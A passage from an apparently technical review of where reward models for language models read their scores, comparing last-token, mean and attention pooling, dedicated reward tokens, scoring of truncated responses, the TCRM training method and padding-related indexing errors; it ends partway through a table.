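The best reading position may vary from task to task, so AdaJudge, a system by Miao and colleagues, lets the model select it. In the first of its two stages, called refinement, AdaJudge passes the language model's hidden states through extra transformer blocks (two for Phi-3.5-mini and three for the Qwen3 models) and blends the blocks' outputs using learned weights that depend on the input. Miao and colleagues refine the hidden states because pretraining shapes them for predicting the next token, which may hide the small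 differences that decide a preference.

The second stage reads the refined hidden states in three ways. It takes the vector at the last response token, the mean over the response tokens, and an attention-pooled vector over all tokens, prompt included. Each vector has its own head, which gives the scores s_L, s_M and s_A. A small network called the router receives the three vectors together with the mean of the prompt's vectors, and outputs weights π that add up to 1. The final score is

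r = π_L·s_L + π_M·s_M + π_A·s_A

If the three scores are 1.2, −0.3 and 0.4 and the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the final score is 0.24 − 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.21. The router's input includes vectors from the response as well as the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt can get different weights.

The training loss includes a small penalty to discourage the router from relying on a single readout. The penalty applies when the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, falls below a target of 0.7, or 0.65 for Qwen3-8B. An even split between two readouts has an entropy of 0.69. For Qwen3-4B, putting all the weight on one readout adds only 0.01 × 0.7² ≈ 0.005 to the loss.

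AdaJudge beat both baselines on every base model. On RM-Bench it scored 61.5% with Phi-3.5-mini, 70.8% with Qwen3-4B and 71.1% with Qwen3-8B, which is 1.6, 1.4 and 3.8 points above mean pooling. On JudgeBench it led mean pooling by 15, 7 and 9 pairs with the same three models. No single margin on the Qwen3 models is decisive, but their agreement across models and benchmarks is some evidence that AdaJudge is better. The margins don't isolate the effect of the readout, because AdaJudge also has extra transformer blocks. On Qwen3-8B it took 10.8 hours to train, compared with 7.5 for either baseline. The paper lists one set of training settings for each base model, and if Miao and colleagues tuned those settings for AdaJudge, the baselines were at a disadvantage.

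In one ablation on Qwen3-4B, Miao and colleagues removed the extra blocks and applied the mixture of three readouts directly to the language model's hidden states. This version scored 69.8% on RM-Bench and judged 219 of 350 pairs correctly on JudgeBench, compared with 69.4% and 224 pairs for mean pooling alone. The mixture therefore showed no clear gain over mean pooling, although it beat last-token readout by 2.2 points on RM-Bench.

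The other ablation kept the extra blocks and used one readout at a time. Attention pooling scored 69.5% on RM-Bench and 228 pairs on JudgeBench, ahead of mean pooling's 67.4% and 225 pairs and behind AdaJudge's 70.8% and 231 pairs. This is the only direct test of learned pooling against mean pooling among these experiments, and learned pooling led by 2.1 points on RM-Bench but by only three pairs on JudgeBench.

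The ablation with the extra blocks also reversed the safety result. On the language model's own hidden states, mean pooling had beaten last-token readout by 85.8% to 80.8%. On the refined hidden states, last-token readout won by 84.7% to 77.0%, a swing of 12.7 points with the same base model. Mean pooling on the refined states led on mathematics by 68.0% to 65.0%, although the last token was supposed to have the advantage there. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that refinement spreads local evidence across the sequence, so that averaging can pick it up. The method section doesn't specify a causal mask for the added blocks, and if they attend in both directions, earlier positions can encode a wrong final answer directly. Neither explanation accounts for why mean pooling lost its advantage on safety.

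The two comparisons may also average over different tokens, because the mean inside AdaJudge leaves out the prompt. Consistent with this, accuracy on the hard comparisons fell from 41.4% with the original mean baseline to 34.8% with the mean over refined hidden states, which was also the accuracy of last-token readout on Qwen3-8B. Random variation between runs could also explain part of the reversal. Whatever the cause, the experiments don't support a rule that averaging is better for safety and the last token is better for mathematics.

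The router's weights are hard to interpret. Miao and colleagues averaged them for the Qwen3-4B version over the preferred responses in each domain. Attention pooling received more weight on code and mathematics, mean pooling received more on safety, and the last token received little everywhere. Mean pooling was the worst readout on safety when used alone, but the branches were trained together and may have learned to complement one another. The weights also don't measure influence, because each one multiplies a score whose scale isn't fixed. A readout with a weight of 0.1 and scores from −20 to 20 can move the total by 4.0, while one with a weight of 0.6 and scores from −3 to 3 can move it by 3.6. Attention pooling can also concentrate on the last token, so a small weight on the last-token branch doesn't show that the last position is unimportant.

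### Probes on an unchanged language model

All the comparisons so far trained the language model along with the head. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, trained only small classifiers on the hidden states of Llama2-7B, a base model without safety training. They fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer's hidden states and used a learned gate to combine the probes' outputs into one reward. The training data were human comparisons of safer and less safe answers from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

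The test was best-of-N selection. Llama2-7B generated several answers to each risky prompt, the answer with the highest reward was selected, and two independent classifiers, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, labeled it safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of answers each classifier labeled unsafe, with Llama Guard 2 first, so lower is better.

| Prompts | Base model, no selection | Selection by last-token reward | Selection by averaged reward |
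|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-teaming | 32.5 / 56.6 | 18.7 / 35.7 | 31.6 / 59.0 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 31.9 / 22.2 | 22.1 / 13.4 | 21.5 / 16.7 |
| Salad-Bench | 35.2 / 68.3 | 17.7 / 43.4 | 43.4 / 77.3 |
| Real-Toxic-Prompt | 16.4 / 65.9 | 9.5 / 42.3 | 13.2 / 53.5 |

Across the eight measurements, the average unsafe rate was 41% without selection, 25% with the last-token reward and 40% with the averaged reward. The last-token reward gave a lower unsafe rate than the averaged reward in seven of the eight, and in the other the averaged reward was better by 0.6 points. On Salad-Bench, the averaged reward did worse than no selection, so it tended to rank unsafe answers above safe ones.

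Deng and colleagues, whose paper also circulates as *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models*, suspect that the cause is irrelevant text in the average, but length is another possible cause. In the few examples they examined, unsafe answers from untrained models tended to be longer and more complex than safe ones. They describe the alternative only as an average across tokens. If that average includes the prompt, its value depends on the length of the answer. A reward that rose with length would favor the kind of answer that these examples suggest is unsafe.

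The gap is much too wide to come from the choice of test prompts, but it was measured on one base model and one task. Deng and colleagues also tried the last-token reward on other models, but did not compare it with averaging there. Across three of the prompt sets, the last-token reward lowered the average unsafe rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 26.1% to 14.4%, but that of Llama2-13B only from 38.4% to 36.3%. If the same probing method can work well on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and barely at all on the 13-billion-parameter version, the ranking of readouts may also change between base models.

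Their result also conflicts with research on text embeddings, where averaging works better, although both sets of experiments use pretrained language models without fine-tuning. The embedding tests measure whether two texts have similar meanings, which depends on all the content, and mostly use the vectors without training anything on top. A safety probe is trained to detect one property, and the model may already represent that property at the last token of the text because it affects which words come next. This would explain the disagreement, but neither line of work tested it.

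### The results side by side

The rows below start with the comparisons that trained the language model and end with the one that kept it frozen. All figures are percentages, and except in the last row they are accuracies, where higher is better.

| Comparison | Base model | What trained | Measure | Last token | Mean | Other readouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Language model and linear head | Four preference test sets, curves only | Highest | Below last token | EOS clearly below last token, max pooling lowest |
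| *You Only Judge Once* | Molmo2-4B | LoRA and two-layer head | Average of six benchmarks | 64.8 | 64.6 | First and last token combined: 62.7 to 63.4 |
| Miao and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini | LoRA and nonlinear head | RM-Bench / JudgeBench | 34.4 / 43.1 | 59.9 / 53.1 | AdaJudge: 61.5 / 57.4 |
| Miao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | LoRA and nonlinear head | RM-Bench / JudgeBench | 67.6 / 62.3 | 69.4 / 64.0 | AdaJudge: 70.8 / 66.0 |
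| Miao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | LoRA and nonlinear head | RM-Bench / JudgeBench | 67.3 / 63.1 | 67.3 / 63.4 | AdaJudge: 71.1 / 66.0 |
| Miao and colleagues, refined hidden states | Qwen3-4B | LoRA, extra blocks and nonlinear head | RM-Bench safety / mathematics | 84.7 / 65.0 | 77.0 / 68.0 | Attention pooling: 81.4 / 68.0 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama2-7B | Linear probes and layer gate only | Unsafe answers, average of eight measurements (lower is better) | 25.4 | 39.5 | No selection: 41.1 |

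In the successful LoRA runs, overall accuracies for last token and mean pooling differ by at most two points, whereas changing the readout of fixed hidden states moved the unsafe rate by 14 points. This fits the expectation that fine-tuning narrows the gap between readouts, since a probe on fixed hidden states can only use what pretraining left at the positions it reads. By the same reasoning, a small model or a short training run should leave more of the gap. This could explain both Phi-3.5-mini and the EOS result on LLaMA, although a failed training run would explain Phi-3.5-mini equally well.

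The table can't confirm the explanation, because the experiments also differ in base model, task and measure, and none of them isolates the effect of including the prompt in the mean. A direct test would use one base model and one dataset, train the head alone in some runs and the whole model in others, and repeat each run with several seeds.

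## Reward models that read a dedicated token

Cheng and colleagues' experiment on LLaMA leaves a designer with two positions where the head could read the score, each with a drawback. The last word varies from response to response, and the base model may have no useful representation of the EOS token after it. Some developers avoid both problems by adding a token used only to mark where the head reads the score.

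### What published reward models read

OpenAI's 2020 reward model for summarisation read its score at the EOS token of its base model, as Huang and colleagues explain, and their reproduction does the same. Chat models usually end each turn with a different token, the end-of-turn token, which is inserted by a fixed format called the chat template. Huang and colleagues suspect that the choice of token matters less than ending every completion with some special token. A reward model that scores the last non-padding token of chat-formatted text reads its score at the end-of-turn token by default, or at the newline after it if the template adds one. Either token can work, provided that the same template formats the text in training and in use.

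Other reward models, like *ToolComp*'s, read their scores from a token that plays no part in the conversation. The InternLM2-Reward models, which Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM project trained on 2.4 million preference pairs, do the same. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses nine such tokens in a reward model that scores videos of robots.

| Reward model | Year | Where the head reads | Other role of that token |
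|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summarisation model, as Huang and colleagues describe it | 2020 | Base model's EOS | Ends texts |
| Huang and colleagues, built on Pythia | 2024 | Base model's EOS | Ends texts |
| InternLM2-Reward | 2024 | Reward token after the end of the last turn | None |
| *ToolComp* | 2025 | Special token between the completion and EOS | None |
| Nikulkov, built on Qwen3 8B | 2026 | Final response token, normally EOS | Ends responses |
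| *You Only Judge Once* | 2026 | Last token of each response, before any separator | Part of the response |
| AdaJudge | 2026 | Blend of last token, mean and attention pooling | Part of the response |
| ROBOMETER | 2026 | Eight progress tokens and one preference token | None |

### How the token produces a score

The developer first adds the token to the vocabulary, either by adding a row to the embedding table, which holds the starting vector for each token, or by reusing a row the base model left unused. Registering the token as special makes the tokeniser always turn it into a single ID. *You Only Judge Once* relies on the same property for its separator, which helps the code find where each response ends.

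Code then appends the token to every prompt-response pair, both in training and at inference. The preference loss depends only on the head's output at this token. Its gradient flows back through all the layers to the token's embedding, so the preference data can train the embedding too.

*State of GPT* (Karpathy, 2023), a talk at Microsoft's Build conference, illustrates this with one prompt and three completions. The head outputs 1.2, 0.2 and −0.5 at the three reward tokens. The resulting Bradley–Terry probabilities are 0.73 for the first completion over the second, 0.67 for the second over the third, and 0.85 for the first over the third. During reinforcement learning, code appends the reward token to each new completion and reads the frozen reward model's score at that token. The policy trains only on the completion's own tokens, so it never learns to produce the reward token.

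Inside the transformer, the reward token acts much like attention pooling. Let e be its embedding. Leaving aside normalisation and position information, each attention head in the first layer computes a query q = W_Q·e and weights the earlier tokens by

a_i = exp(q·k_i/√d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j/√d)

where k_i is a key vector computed from token *i*, d is the length of the keys, and the sum includes the reward token itself. Because e is the same for every text, so is q, and it plays the part that the learned vector u plays in attention pooling. Later layers compute new queries from what the earlier ones gathered, so the pooling happens in many steps. An EOS token also gives a constant query, while the last word of a response gives a different one each time. On this account, a dedicated token has a structural advantage over the last word but none over EOS.

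### Karpathy's remark about OpenAI

Huang and colleagues cite the talk for their claim that OpenAI's newer GPT systems read the reward at a special reward token. Karpathy worked at OpenAI when he gave the talk, and his slides introduce the method as a way to train a ChatGPT-style assistant, so the talk is reasonable evidence that OpenAI used reward tokens in 2023. However, he called the method an "emerging recipe" and did not name a model whose reward model used the token. He also noted that OpenAI had released little about how it trained GPT-4, and he took his pretraining figures from GPT-3 and LLaMA instead. The talk does not show whether OpenAI's later models still use reward tokens.

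XTuner's *偏好数据集*, the open training toolkit's documentation page on preference datasets, is more definite. The toolkit adds a reward token at the end of the dialogue and computes the loss only there, and the page attributes this same procedure to ChatGPT's training method without citing a source.

### InternLM2's reward token

InternLM released its reward-model training techniques in XTuner, so InternLM2-Reward probably uses a reward token. The model card doesn't mention one, and its example passes conversations to a scoring function without showing the text that the model receives.

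The model's code confirms that it reads the score from the reward token. In *move tensor if necessary*, a small fix that lodrick-the-lafted proposed for the 20-billion-parameter version, a comment just above the change describes the step as getting the "end reward token's score". The code keeps a running total of the attention mask from left to right and picks the first position where the total reaches its maximum. This is the last real token, whether the padding is on the left or the right. For the mask 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the totals are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, so it picks the third position. For 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the totals are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, so it picks the fifth.

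These lines don't search for the reward token but rely on an earlier step to put it last. The documentation of LightLLM, software for running language models, shows the expected layout in a test query, where the assistant's answer is followed by the end-of-turn token, a newline and then the reward token. If a developer leaves out the reward token, the code selects the newline and still returns a score. It also returns a score from the wrong token if an input limit cuts off the end of the text. A dedicated token therefore prevents misreading only if the code checks that it is there.

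### ROBOMETER's progress and preference tokens

A designer can also add several tokens that answer different questions. Liang and colleagues built ROBOMETER on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a causally masked model that accepts images and video, and trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Each training input contains an instruction, such as a task for the robot, and two eight-frame videos. A progress token follows each frame of the first video, and one preference token follows the second video.

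The causal mask means the progress token after frame *t* depends only on the instruction and the first *t* frames. One small network reads each progress token to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed, and another estimates whether it has succeeded. For an expert demonstration, the target at frame *t* is t/8, which the loss spreads over ten bins between 0 and 1. At frame 3 the target is 0.375. If the bin centres lie at 0.05, 0.15 and so on, the training label puts a weight of 0.75 on 0.35 and 0.25 on 0.45, which gives a weighted average of 0.375. When ROBOMETER scores a video, it uses its predicted weights to take the same kind of average over the bin centres.

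The preference token can depend on both videos, and a third network uses it to predict which video carries out the instruction better. Failed attempts have no reliable progress labels, so the model learns from them through this comparison. Liang and colleagues also create pairs by running part of a successful video backwards, or by pairing a video with one of a different task. They give both videos the same number of frames so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

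ROBOMETER's progress tokens avoid the problem that Nikulkov found halfway through responses, where ordinary training had not taught the head to score incomplete text. The progress loss applies at all eight tokens, so each intermediate output has its own training target. This requires a label for each frame, which the rule t/8 provides for a successful demonstration. Text preferences usually come as one choice between whole responses, so adding tokens along a response would create more places to read a score without providing targets to train them on.

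An added token's position also affects how much it disturbs the base model. Liang and colleagues introduced their tokens to extract rewards without disrupting what the model had learned in pretraining. A token at the very end meets that aim in one respect, because the mask stops earlier hidden states from depending on it. A progress token in the middle of the input can change the hidden states that come after it. For example, frames 4 to 8 and the whole second video can attend to the token after frame 3, so it can change all of their hidden states.

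The paper reports a 14% average improvement over earlier robot reward models in how well scores follow the true order of progress, and a 32% relative improvement in telling successful attempts from poor ones. These figures compare whole systems with different training data, so they don't measure the tokens' contribution.

### One role, but an untrained embedding

A dedicated token appears only where the score is read, so code can't mistake it for padding, as can happen with EOS when the two share an ID. It is also useful when several conversations share one row of a batch. XTuner's *Reward Model 介绍*, an introduction to its reward-model training, notes that preferred and rejected responses differ in length, which wastes memory on padding, and XTuner uses variable-length attention to reduce the waste. The last real token in a shared row belongs only to the last conversation, but code can find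 where to read the score for each conversation by searching for the dedicated token.

The usual objection is that the new token's embedding starts untrained, while pretraining has already shaped the embedding of EOS. A short run can change the new embedding only slightly, as with the EOS token in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. With Huang and colleagues' settings, one pass over 92,858 pairs would move no entry of the embedding by much more than about 0.002. Developers often initialise embeddings with random entries of around 0.02, so the vector would end training close to where it began, and the layers above would have to do most of the adapting. At the same batch size, the 2.4 million pairs behind InternLM2-Reward would give about 26 times as many steps, so the embedding could change much more.

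LoRA can make the problem worse because developers usually apply its small added matrices to the attention and feed-forward layers and leave the embedding table frozen. A new token then keeps its random vector for the whole run unless the developer makes that row trainable. Developers can avoid this simply by copying the embedding of EOS or the end-of-turn token into the new row, so that the reward token starts out behaving much like a token the model has already been trained on.

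The advantage EOS gets from pretraining may also be smaller than the objection assumes. Karpathy describes how developers pack unrelated documents into long rows, separated by a special end-of-text token. A model needs almost nothing from the preceding document to predict what follows that token, so pretraining does little to teach it to gather a summary of the text there. The model has to learn this from the preference loss, whether its score is read from EOS or from a new token. Chat models get more training on end-of-turn tokens, but it is unclear how much this helps them judge quality.

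The sources on reward tokens don't show whether they work better than EOS. Karpathy's slides, XTuner's page on preference data and InternLM's model card present or use a reward token but give no results for a matched model that reads EOS. Huang and colleagues mention the reward token as an alternative to EOS but don't test it. InternLM2-Reward is evidence that the design can work well. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences, InternLM reports scores of 89.5 for the 20-billion-parameter model, 86.6 for the 7-billion and 80.6 for the 1.8-billion. Those scores also reflect the base models, the training data and a modified loss, so they can't show that a reward token beats EOS. The two mechanisms are similar, so any difference is likely to be small when training is long and the token's embedding starts from a sensible value.

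### The token on unfinished responses

Code can append a reward token to any text, including a response that the length limit cut off mid-sentence. An EOS readout has no token to read in that case, so the dedicated token removes one source of error. But the resulting score isn't necessarily meaningful. If the reward token followed only finished responses in training, the model was never trained to score unfinished ones. It may even have learned to treat the reward token as a sign that the response is over, which is especially likely with *ToolComp*'s order, where the token comes before EOS and its hidden state can't depend on whether an EOS follows.

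Chat formatting can hide the difference between a truncated answer and a finished one. Another example on InternLM's model card generates ten answers of up to 512 tokens each to a request for an article about the AI revolution, then uses the reward model to pick the best. The code removes the special tokens from each answer and puts the remaining text back into a conversation for scoring. If the formatting step then closes the assistant's turn, as in LightLLM's test query, an article cut off at token 512 gets the same end-of-turn token and reward token as a finished one. The reward model can then detect the cut only from the text, for example from an unfinished sentence.

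## What a trained reward model says about an unfinished response

When code adds an end-of-turn token to a truncated answer, the head computes the score at the same kind of token as in training. Without that token, the last real token is an ordinary word or part of one, where standard training never corrects the head's output. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model only on its scores at EOS, then printed its outputs along one summary. The table lists some of them.

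| Token | Be | en | with | GF | for | … | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head output | −4.87 | −4.47 | −5.85 | −4.99 | −7.04 | … | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Each number is also the score that a last-token readout would give if the summary stopped there. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the full summary has a 0.60 probability of being preferred to the same text without EOS. The probability is 0.92 against the text cut after "alone" and 0.99 against the text cut after "me".

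Huang and colleagues found that outputs before EOS were almost always negative, for every policy and reward model they examined. The sign depends on where they set the zero point, but the gap between these outputs and the EOS score does not. The steep rise over the last few tokens suggests that the output partly depends on how finished the text looks, since a question mark is a natural place for a summary to end. The rise comes from only one trace, though, and the 1-billion-parameter reward models ranked just 63% of validation pairs correctly.

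### In what sense the score is undefined

Huang and colleagues argue that a response without EOS has no defined reward, because the loss was applied only at EOS. Their code still returns a score, which it reads at the token before the first padding token, or at the last token if there is no padding. If that token isn't EOS, PPO replaces the score with a fixed constant.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved a formal version of the argument. The Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses contains only their scores, so changing the score of an unfinished text doesn't change the loss. In their extreme example, a reward model gives 0 to every prefix and the whole score at the final token, and still fits the preference data.

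The proof treats each text's score as a separate value that can be set freely. But a transformer computes all its scores with the same weights, so training on complete responses also changes the scores of incomplete ones. "Undefined" therefore means that the loss doesn't constrain the score, and experiments are needed to find out what it tracks. The problem may also be milder for a reward model trained to read its score at the last word, like Cheng and colleagues' LLaMA model, because ordinary words were already in the scoring position during training.

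A reward model that reads its score from the last token will score an unfinished response without flagging that the ending is missing. If the score is read from the end-of-sequence (EOS) token instead, the code needs an explicit rule for responses that lack one, such as raising an error or returning a constant. If the rule is to fall back on the last real token, the model scores unfinished responses from their last token, even though it wasn't trained to score such responses.

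Mean pooling always has tokens to average, so it also returns a number without warning. Suppose a response that would have had T tokens stops after k. With a linear head and an average over the response only, the two scores differ by

r_full − r_cut = ((T − k)/T)·(m_tail − r_cut)

where m_tail is the average head output over the missing tokens. When only a few tokens are missing, the factor (T − k)/T is close to zero, so mean pooling gives a slightly truncated response almost the same score as the finished one, whether the missing text was a polite closing line or the answer.

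An average that includes the prompt can even favour truncated responses, because it can give longer responses higher scores and truncated responses are among the longest in their batch.

### What partial scores track

The most direct test checks whether a reward model still prefers the right response when it reads only the beginning of each. The near-chance accuracy that Nikulkov measured for Qwen3 8B halfway through responses was typical of the smaller models he tested. Accuracy was between 48.0% and 52.3% for the four smallest Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and 51.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. It reached 60.1% for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The larger models therefore learned something about unfinished text without being trained on it, but far less than about finished text, where they were right more than 93% of the time.

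Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, found a similar weakness in much shorter openings. They took pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between dialogue responses, and cut both responses in each pair to the same number of tokens. Reward models trained on complete responses gave the higher score to the opening of the preferred response in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens.

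These figures are less bad than they look, because the opening of a response contains limited evidence of its quality. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the openings in place of human readers, and at 50 tokens those judgements matched the labels of the complete responses less than 65% of the time. Even with complete responses, Nikulkov's standard reward model reached only 72.2% on HH-RLHF, so 60% is closer to the practical maximum than to perfect accuracy.

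Missing evidence explains less of the failure at the halfway point. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on responses cut to 50% or 40% of their tokens were about as accurate on RewardBench as those trained on full responses. Accuracy fell slightly when only 33% or 25% remained. The first half of a response often contains enough information to predict the preference, but a standard reward model's head doesn't use it when the score is read at that point.

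Other experiments found that partial scores work well. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024), Sun, Haider and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to one prompt and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end, using an ordinary reward model built on Mistral-7B. The two scores were substantially correlated. The answer with the highest final score had scored 2.92 at 256 tokens, and stopping every answer that scored lower at that point would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens while keeping that answer.

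Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (*Adaptive Blockwise Search*, 2025) generated responses block by block, keeping the block whose partial text scored highest. For harmlessness, they used a small reward model built on DeBERTa. They report a positive correlation between the scores of partial and complete responses. On HH-RLHF prompts, the method also beat choosing among 30 complete responses for all eight language models tested, by 1 to 12 points in win rate as judged by GPT-4.1.

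Much of the disagreement may come from which responses are being compared. Sun and colleagues illustrate their idea with a request for help stealing from a bank account, where one answer refuses and another begins to explain how hackers work. The opening words are nearly enough to tell which is better. In many preference pairs, though, both responses are reasonable attempts and differ only in details. A correlation across 1,000 answers can also be high because the worst answers are easy to identify, even if the model ranks similar answers poorly.

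The reading position may matter too. DeBERTa is an encoder, so it reads its score from the same classification token however much text it receives. If the scoring code for a causal model wraps each partial answer in a chat template, the head reads a closing token instead of a word in mid-sentence. In both cases, the score comes from a position used in training, although the text is incomplete. Nikulkov read scores from the middle of the sequence, so the position was untrained and the text was also incomplete.

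Partial scores can rank unfinished answers correctly against each other but still misrank them against finished ones. In Sun and colleagues' example, the refusal scored 2.92 when cut and 8.19 when complete, while the harmful answer scored −1.88 and −0.50. The refusal ranked higher both times, but cutting it lowered its score by 5.27 points. Their algorithm ranks finished answers alongside answers still in progress, so a finished answer with a score of 4 would rank above the partial refusal, even though the refusal would score higher once complete.

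### Training every position to predict the final score

Nikulkov's remedy is Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), which trains the head at every response token toward the expected final score:

s_t = E[s_T | prompt and first t response tokens]

Suppose 60% of the responses that begin with a certain opening score 2 and the other 40% score −3. The right score for the opening is the average, 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

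TCRM keeps the Bradley–Terry loss on the final scores and adds two terms for each response:

L_lookahead = Σ (s_t − s_T)²

L_smooth = Σ (s_t − s_(t+1))²

Both sums run over every response token except the last. The first term pulls each output toward the final score. Because the mean minimises squared error, the output for a partial response that could end in many ways settles at the mean of their final scores. The second term pulls each output toward the next one, which passes information about the ending backward one token at a time. The training code treats s_T and s_(t+1) as fixed targets in these terms, so neither term pulls the final score toward the earlier outputs.

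The smoothness term has a weight of 0.1 and the lookahead term 0.01. With the invented outputs for "It is Lima." (−2.0, −2.4, 0.6, −0.2 and 1.0), the two sums are 11.24 and 22.16, which add 1.12 and 0.22 to the loss. Most of the smoothness penalty comes from the 3-point jump at "Lima". That jump is informative, so the term also discourages some changes that a good reward model should make.

The two terms match the standard ways to train PPO's value model. The lookahead term matches the Monte Carlo method, which uses the observed outcome as the target, and the smoothness term matches temporal-difference learning, which uses the next estimate. Huang and colleagues start their value model as a copy of the reward model, so its early outputs show the pattern in the table above. PPO then trains it into something like a reward model for every token. TCRM does similar training before PPO, on preference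 data.

Nikulkov trained standard and TCRM reward models from the same starting checkpoints. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each ranked correctly.

| Base model | Standard, final token | TCRM, final token | Standard, halfway | TCRM, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 50.4 | 78.1 |
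| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 84.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the halfway improvement as 50% to 88.9%, but these figures come from different models. The 32-billion-parameter model that reached 88.9% started from 60.1%. The gain is still large, with almost no loss of final accuracy. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average squared distance between the intermediate outputs and the final score fell from 13.62 to 1.22, so a typical gap shrank from about 3.7 points to 1.1.

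The weights have to be chosen carefully. With only the lookahead term, Llama's halfway accuracy rose to 77.9% at a weight of 0.01, but its final accuracy dropped to 72.8% at a weight of 1.0. Nikulkov writes that final accuracy falls faster when the targets are not held fixed. His tables show the reverse at a weight of 1.0, with 83.8% for the version without fixed targets, so either the table labels are swapped or the claim is wrong. At the small weight he used, the two versions are practically equal.

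The gains also depend on the data. A TCRM model trained on the Skywork preference dataset reached 84.6% accuracy halfway through Skywork responses but only 58.0% halfway through HH-RLHF responses. Its final-token accuracy fell similarly, from 92.1% to 62.6%, so intermediate scores seem to transfer about as poorly as final-token scores.

The expected-score property holds only approximately. In Nikulkov's checks, the outputs were too low early in preferred responses and too high early in rejected ones. Some of this is inevitable, because the model cannot yet predict which response will win. More seriously, high intermediate scores tended to be followed by even higher final scores. True expectations would not show this pattern, so the model's forecasts are too cautious.

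### A forecast is not a grade

An accurate forecast may still be the wrong score for a truncated response. Nikulkov notes that the expected score measures how the text is likely to turn out, not the quality of the partial text. If a user asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response stops after "0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5", an accurate forecast is high because most continuations would complete the list correctly, even though the delivered answer is missing four numbers.

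The forecast also assumes that the text will continue as responses in the training data did. A policy that repeats itself until the length limit may never finish, so an expectation based on finished responses can be too high. This limitation matters less when TCRM replaces PPO's value model, which has to make forecasts for unfinished responses. Using one frozen TCRM model as both reward and value model in PPO cut peak GPU memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and a separate reward model gave comparable scores.

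*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead defines the score of a prefix as the score of its best possible completion, and enforces this with a training constraint that ties each prefix to its best next token. The opening in the earlier example would then score 2 instead of 0. This definition suits a search procedure that can look for the best ending, but it would score a response that has already stopped even more leniently.

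Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on pairs of prefixes, labelling each pair with the preference between the complete responses. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that the first prefix belongs to the preferred response. In a summarisation test, guiding a frozen language model token by token with this reward model gave an average reward of 2.36, measured by a separate reward model. An existing method that applied an ordinary reward model to the prefixes reached 1.57. The prefix labels can be misleading, since the losing response may have the better opening. Xie and colleagues therefore drop prefix pairs whose label disagrees with a reference reward model.

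All these tests cut off texts that would have continued normally. Responses that reach a length limit may also be rambling or off topic. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares the scores of 35 responses from an AI dental hygiene coach that reached a length limit with those of 365 complete ones. The scorers were five language models prompted as judges, which have no scalar head. All five gave the truncated responses lower marks for following instructions, by 0.17 to 0.68 on average, but GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete than the finished ones, at 0.807 against 0.781. The sample is small and the two groups contain different responses, so the lower marks may reflect poor content as well as missing endings.

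## Padding and truncation errors that make code read the wrong position

If the code reads the score at the wrong position, a finished response can get the score of an unfinished one. The head returns a number at every position, so the program doesn't crash and the number usually looks plausible. Most of these errors happen when code looks for the last real token in a padded row. Others happen when a length limit or a chat template changes the text before the reward model receives it.

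### Three rules for finding the position

Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and steps back one slot, or takes the last slot if the row has no padding. *Beyond Generative Decoding* sums the attention mask and subtracts one, counting slots from zero. Hugging Face's Transformers library looks for the rightmost token that is not padding. It multiplies each slot's number by one if the token is real and by zero if it is padding, then takes the slot with the largest result.

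Each row below has seven slots. In the two rows that reuse EOS as padding, the EOS and padding tokens have the same ID, so code that compares IDs can't tell them apart.

| Row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right padding | Peru | ? | Lima | . | EOS | PAD | PAD |
| Left padding | PAD | PAD | Peru | ? | Lima | . | EOS |
| Padding on both sides | PAD | Peru | ? | Lima | . | EOS | PAD |
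| EOS reused as padding | Peru | ? | Lima | . | EOS | EOS | EOS |
| Two-turn chat, EOS reused as padding | Hi | Hello | EOS | Peru | ? | Lima | EOS |
| Unterminated response | Peru | ? | Lima | is | the | capital | of |

The next table gives the token each rule selects, with its slot in brackets. The mask here comes from comparing each token's ID with the padding ID.

| Row | First padding token minus one | Mask sum minus one | Rightmost non-padding token |
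|---|---|---|---|
| Right padding | EOS (4) | EOS (4) | EOS (4) |
| Left padding | EOS (6), by accident | Lima (4) | EOS (6) |
| Padding on both sides | PAD (6) | . (4) | EOS (5) |
| EOS reused as padding | . (3) | . (3) | . (3) |
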